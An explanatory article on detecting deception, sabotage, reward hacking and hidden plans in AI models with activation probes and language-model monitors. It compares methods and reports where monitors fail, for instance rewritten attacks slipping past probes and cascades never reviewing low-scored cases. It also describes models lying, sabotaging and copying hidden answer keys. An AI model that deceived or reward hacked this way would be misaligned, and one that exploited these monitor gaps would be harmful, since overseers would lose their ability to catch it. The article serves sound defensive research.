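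In one example, a model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, but it told the truth about faulty software. The original probe flagged the response as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not.

When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on 80% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A linear probe can thus separate honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly when it is trained on the same kind of examples, though it may be relying on quirks of the dataset. The difficulty is getting it to work on other kinds of examples.

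Some probes transfer well. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for falsehoods caught more steps of sabotage by AI agents than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, when both had a false alarm rate of 1%. This held for every agent tested, although the two kinds of monitor were closer on AUROC. The sabotage had already begun by these steps, so the result doesn't show whether the probes can detect a plan for it.

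Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks for monitors of a model's reasoning, some of which require predicting the model's future actions. On data unlike the training data, probes often did better than a prompted GPT-5.2. A classifier that used only word frequencies also often did better than GPT-5.2, so the probes' advantage may not have come from the activations.

### What a high AUROC can hide

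AUROC can make a detector for rare plans look much better than it is, because it covers all thresholds, while a monitor for such plans can use only those with very few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It found 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

These false alarm rates are also per turn. If errors on different turns are independent, a harmless run of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm at the 1% setting.

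The agent was a Gemini model, but this probe used activations recorded while another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processed the agent's runs, so it can't have read the agent's own plan. The result shows that a probe can use one model's activations to judge another model's text, as a text-only predictor would.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning the reward for a task without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a hidden answer key. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for it from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. The company compared average activations on simple artificial code examples with and without such cheating, and used the difference as a direction. The internet passages that activate this direction most include one about computers designed to do well on speed tests and one about an image program that hid information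 it would need later, so the direction seems to represent something more general than cheating in code.

Goodfire claims that the probes find cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. Goodfire is a vendor describing its own method, so independent tests would be valuable. The label is also fairly broad, since it includes copying a memorized solution, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognizing that the task is an evaluation. Recognizing an evaluation may predict cheating, but it isn't a plan to cheat.

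Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, across three open models and three benchmarks. False alarms reduce precision much less when the behavior is this common. If half of all articles contained a hidden advertisement, the publisher's broad method would have a precision of 95% instead of 2%. If 96% of attempts involved reward hacking, a detector that flagged every attempt would have a precision of 96%, so precision would no longer show whether a detector works.

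Probes may also be unnecessary for many of these cases. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* examines cheating that anyone can verify from the output. In the post's experiment, reinforcement learning produced mostly lazy, obvious tricks and almost never the hidden ones, for which a probe would be most useful.

### Running many probes, or a probe and a language model

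Another way to improve coverage is to run many narrow probes. *GateWatch* (2026) describes probes designed for this purpose and stress-tests them by running 1,000 at once. But using more probes also produces more false alarms. If each probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents and their errors are independent, 51 probes together wrongly flag 5%, as many as the publisher's broad method. With 1,000 probes, 63% of harmless documents would cause at least one false alarm.

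Overlapping probes raise fewer false alarms in total than independent ones, but they also add less coverage. Natarajan and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 between the scores of six of their deception probes, including those for forgery, evasion and white lies, so running all six would be little better than running one.

A probe that uses little compute can also select which cases need a check that uses more. McKenzie and colleagues proposed this for high-stakes conversations, and Kramár and colleagues tested it for cyberattacks. Their system has two thresholds. It passes prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends only the rest to a language model, which passes or flags them.

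The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Using the probe and sending about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted most heavily. But the uncertainty was large enough that most of the differences between settings could be due to chance.

Combining the probe with Gemini makes sense because they had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known tricks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini. When a language model had rewritten each attack as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 20.7%. But Gemini can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because it never receives attacks that the probe scores below the lower threshold.

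### The methods side by side

The table compares the main methods for reading later text. The evidence in the last column includes no tests of how well a method detects rare plans. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that decoders like theirs could monitor a model before it writes, but they leave this to future work.

| Method | Output | Labels needed | Size | Cost per reading | Typical failure | Strongest evidence |
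|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A number or class | Examples of each property | Thousands of weights | A weighted sum | Misses kinds absent from training | Merzouk and colleagues' length probe closed half the gap between a text-only predictor and the limit |
| Tele-Lens token probe | A token at a chosen distance | None beyond the model's text | 2.6 million weights for Qwen3-32B | Small matrix products and the output step | Accuracy drops after a few tokens | Over 50% top-five accuracy for the next two tokens in a 7B model |
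| Continuation ParaScope | A paragraph | None | No new weights | Up to 128 generated tokens | Fluent text on the wrong subject | Related subject in 43% of cases, against 4% for a blank prompt |
| Autoencoder map | A paragraph or outline | The model's text, or summaries of it | 75.5 million weights, plus SONAR | A matrix product and decoding | Repetition and wrong details | Related subject in 76% of paragraphs |
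| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | About a million examples | A fine-tuned copy of the model | A generated answer | False statements | Named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier internal method |
| Natural language autoencoder | A free description | Summaries for initial training | Two copies to train, one to read | Up to 500 generated tokens | Invented details, and future text described as past | Edits to descriptions changed a rhyme about half the time |
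| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of words | None | One matrix per layer | A matrix product and the output step | Gives no order or distance | Swapping the directions of two words changed single answers |

Broad methods don't require a list of properties to look for, but most of them take as much compute as generating text with a language model. A company could run a linear probe on every token of every response, but it would probably use an oracle or a natural language autoencoder only on a sample, or on cases already flagged by a probe that uses less compute.

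### Building a plan from small probes

Narrow probes can also recover a plan with many steps if each reading covers one part of it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

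The agent is a recurrent neural network, not a language model, and it has no built-in model of the game. Its internal state has the same shape as the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square, and the agent updates them three times before each move.

For each square, Bush and colleagues asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so they ran 3,000 games and labelled the squares afterwards. A linear probe for one question needs 32 × 5 = 160 weights, and the same probe works for every square.

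Drawn as arrows on the board, the answers in most cases joined up into paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the agent updated its state. In some examples, the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five moves at the start, giving it 15 extra updates, the decoded routes became more accurate.

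Probes trained on the board did far worse, but they received only one square or a 3 × 3 block, which can't show where a distant box or target is. The comparison shows that the agent brings information from elsewhere to each square, but a predictor with access to the whole board would have been a stronger test.

Editing the plan gives better evidence. The probe's weights for one answer form a vector of 32 numbers, and adding it to a square's state pushes the agent towards that answer. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to one square at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random vectors of similar size instead.

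| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits specified only one step of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. This is much closer to changing a plan than forcing a single move would be. Success rates varied widely among the random vectors, so most of the differences are uncertain, but the difference for boxes in layer 3 is clear. Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edit at every move, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would stick to an altered plan after a single edit.

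A revised version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that Bush and colleagues used simple levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. It tests similar probes on hard levels that the agent can't solve greedily. The objection applies mainly to the hand-made levels used for the edits, because Bush and colleagues measured their probes' accuracy on a standard set of levels.

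### Sections instead of squares

To apply this approach to an article, a researcher could treat its sections as the squares and train probes to predict each section's topic. With five sections and 20 possible topics, the probes need to learn only 5 × 20 = 100 section-topic pairs. If no topic repeats, those pairs can form 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 different outlines, too many for any probe to learn as separate classes.

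Open text lacks several things that make this work in Sokoban. Every Sokoban square has a fixed place in the agent's state, so the researchers knew where to read. Nothing comparable shows where a language model's activations should hold information about an article's third section, and that information may not exist until the model has written the second. The number of sections also varies between articles.

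A narrow probe is also limited by its fixed list of answers, which can include every direction a Sokoban player can move but not every topic an article might discuss. If the third section will discuss acupuncture and acupuncture isn't among the 20 topics, the probe has to give a wrong answer. Adding "none of these" as an answer could signal that a broad decoder should read the activations instead. But the probe might not learn to use this answer reliably, because its training examples can't include every topic missing from the list.

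Errors also accumulate across sections, so if each of five section topics is predicted correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole outline is right only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Documents with a fixed form, such as laboratory reports or contracts, would be a sensible place to start because their sections have known roles and a limited range of contents.

### The order of design choices

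The first choice is scale, because it determines what the probe has to predict and how early the warning comes. The publisher wants to know about an advertisement before the model writes the article, so it needs a probe that predicts a property of the whole article. If the publisher could stop the model halfway, it could decode one paragraph at a time. Those predictions would probably be more accurate but would come later.

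The scale limits which positions the probe can read. If the probe must give a warning before the model writes its first word, it can read only prompt tokens. The last prompt token is the obvious choice, but it may not contain the whole plan, so it is worth comparing with a pooled reading of several tokens. The training examples should come from the same positions that the probe will read in use.

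The layer is easier to choose, because the designer can try several and keep the one that works best on separate validation data. The choice of layer may not matter much, though. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, the choice among three layers explained 2.7% of the variation in the probes' scores, while the pair of instructions explained 70.6%. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were similar, at 5.8% and 71.0%. Someone who also wants to edit the plan should test the layers separately for that, because editing the layer that is best for reading the plan may have little effect on the text.

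The target therefore deserves the most effort, and the designer needs at least a provisional one before comparing layers. A yes-or-no label is best for a plan that someone can name and collect examples of, and a set of labels for the parts suits documents with a fixed form. If nobody can say in advance what to look for, the target has to be decoded text or a description. For the publisher's narrow probe, the examples should include honest product reviews, because the probe is most likely to flag those by mistake.

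Controls come last, but the designer has to set data aside for them from the start. Besides using a text-only predictor and repeated sampling as controls, the publisher should leave some kinds of hidden agenda out of the training data and measure how many of them the probe finds, to estimate its coverage. The publisher also needs enough harmless articles to check the false alarm rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, it would have to test about 3,000 of them without a false alarm, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.
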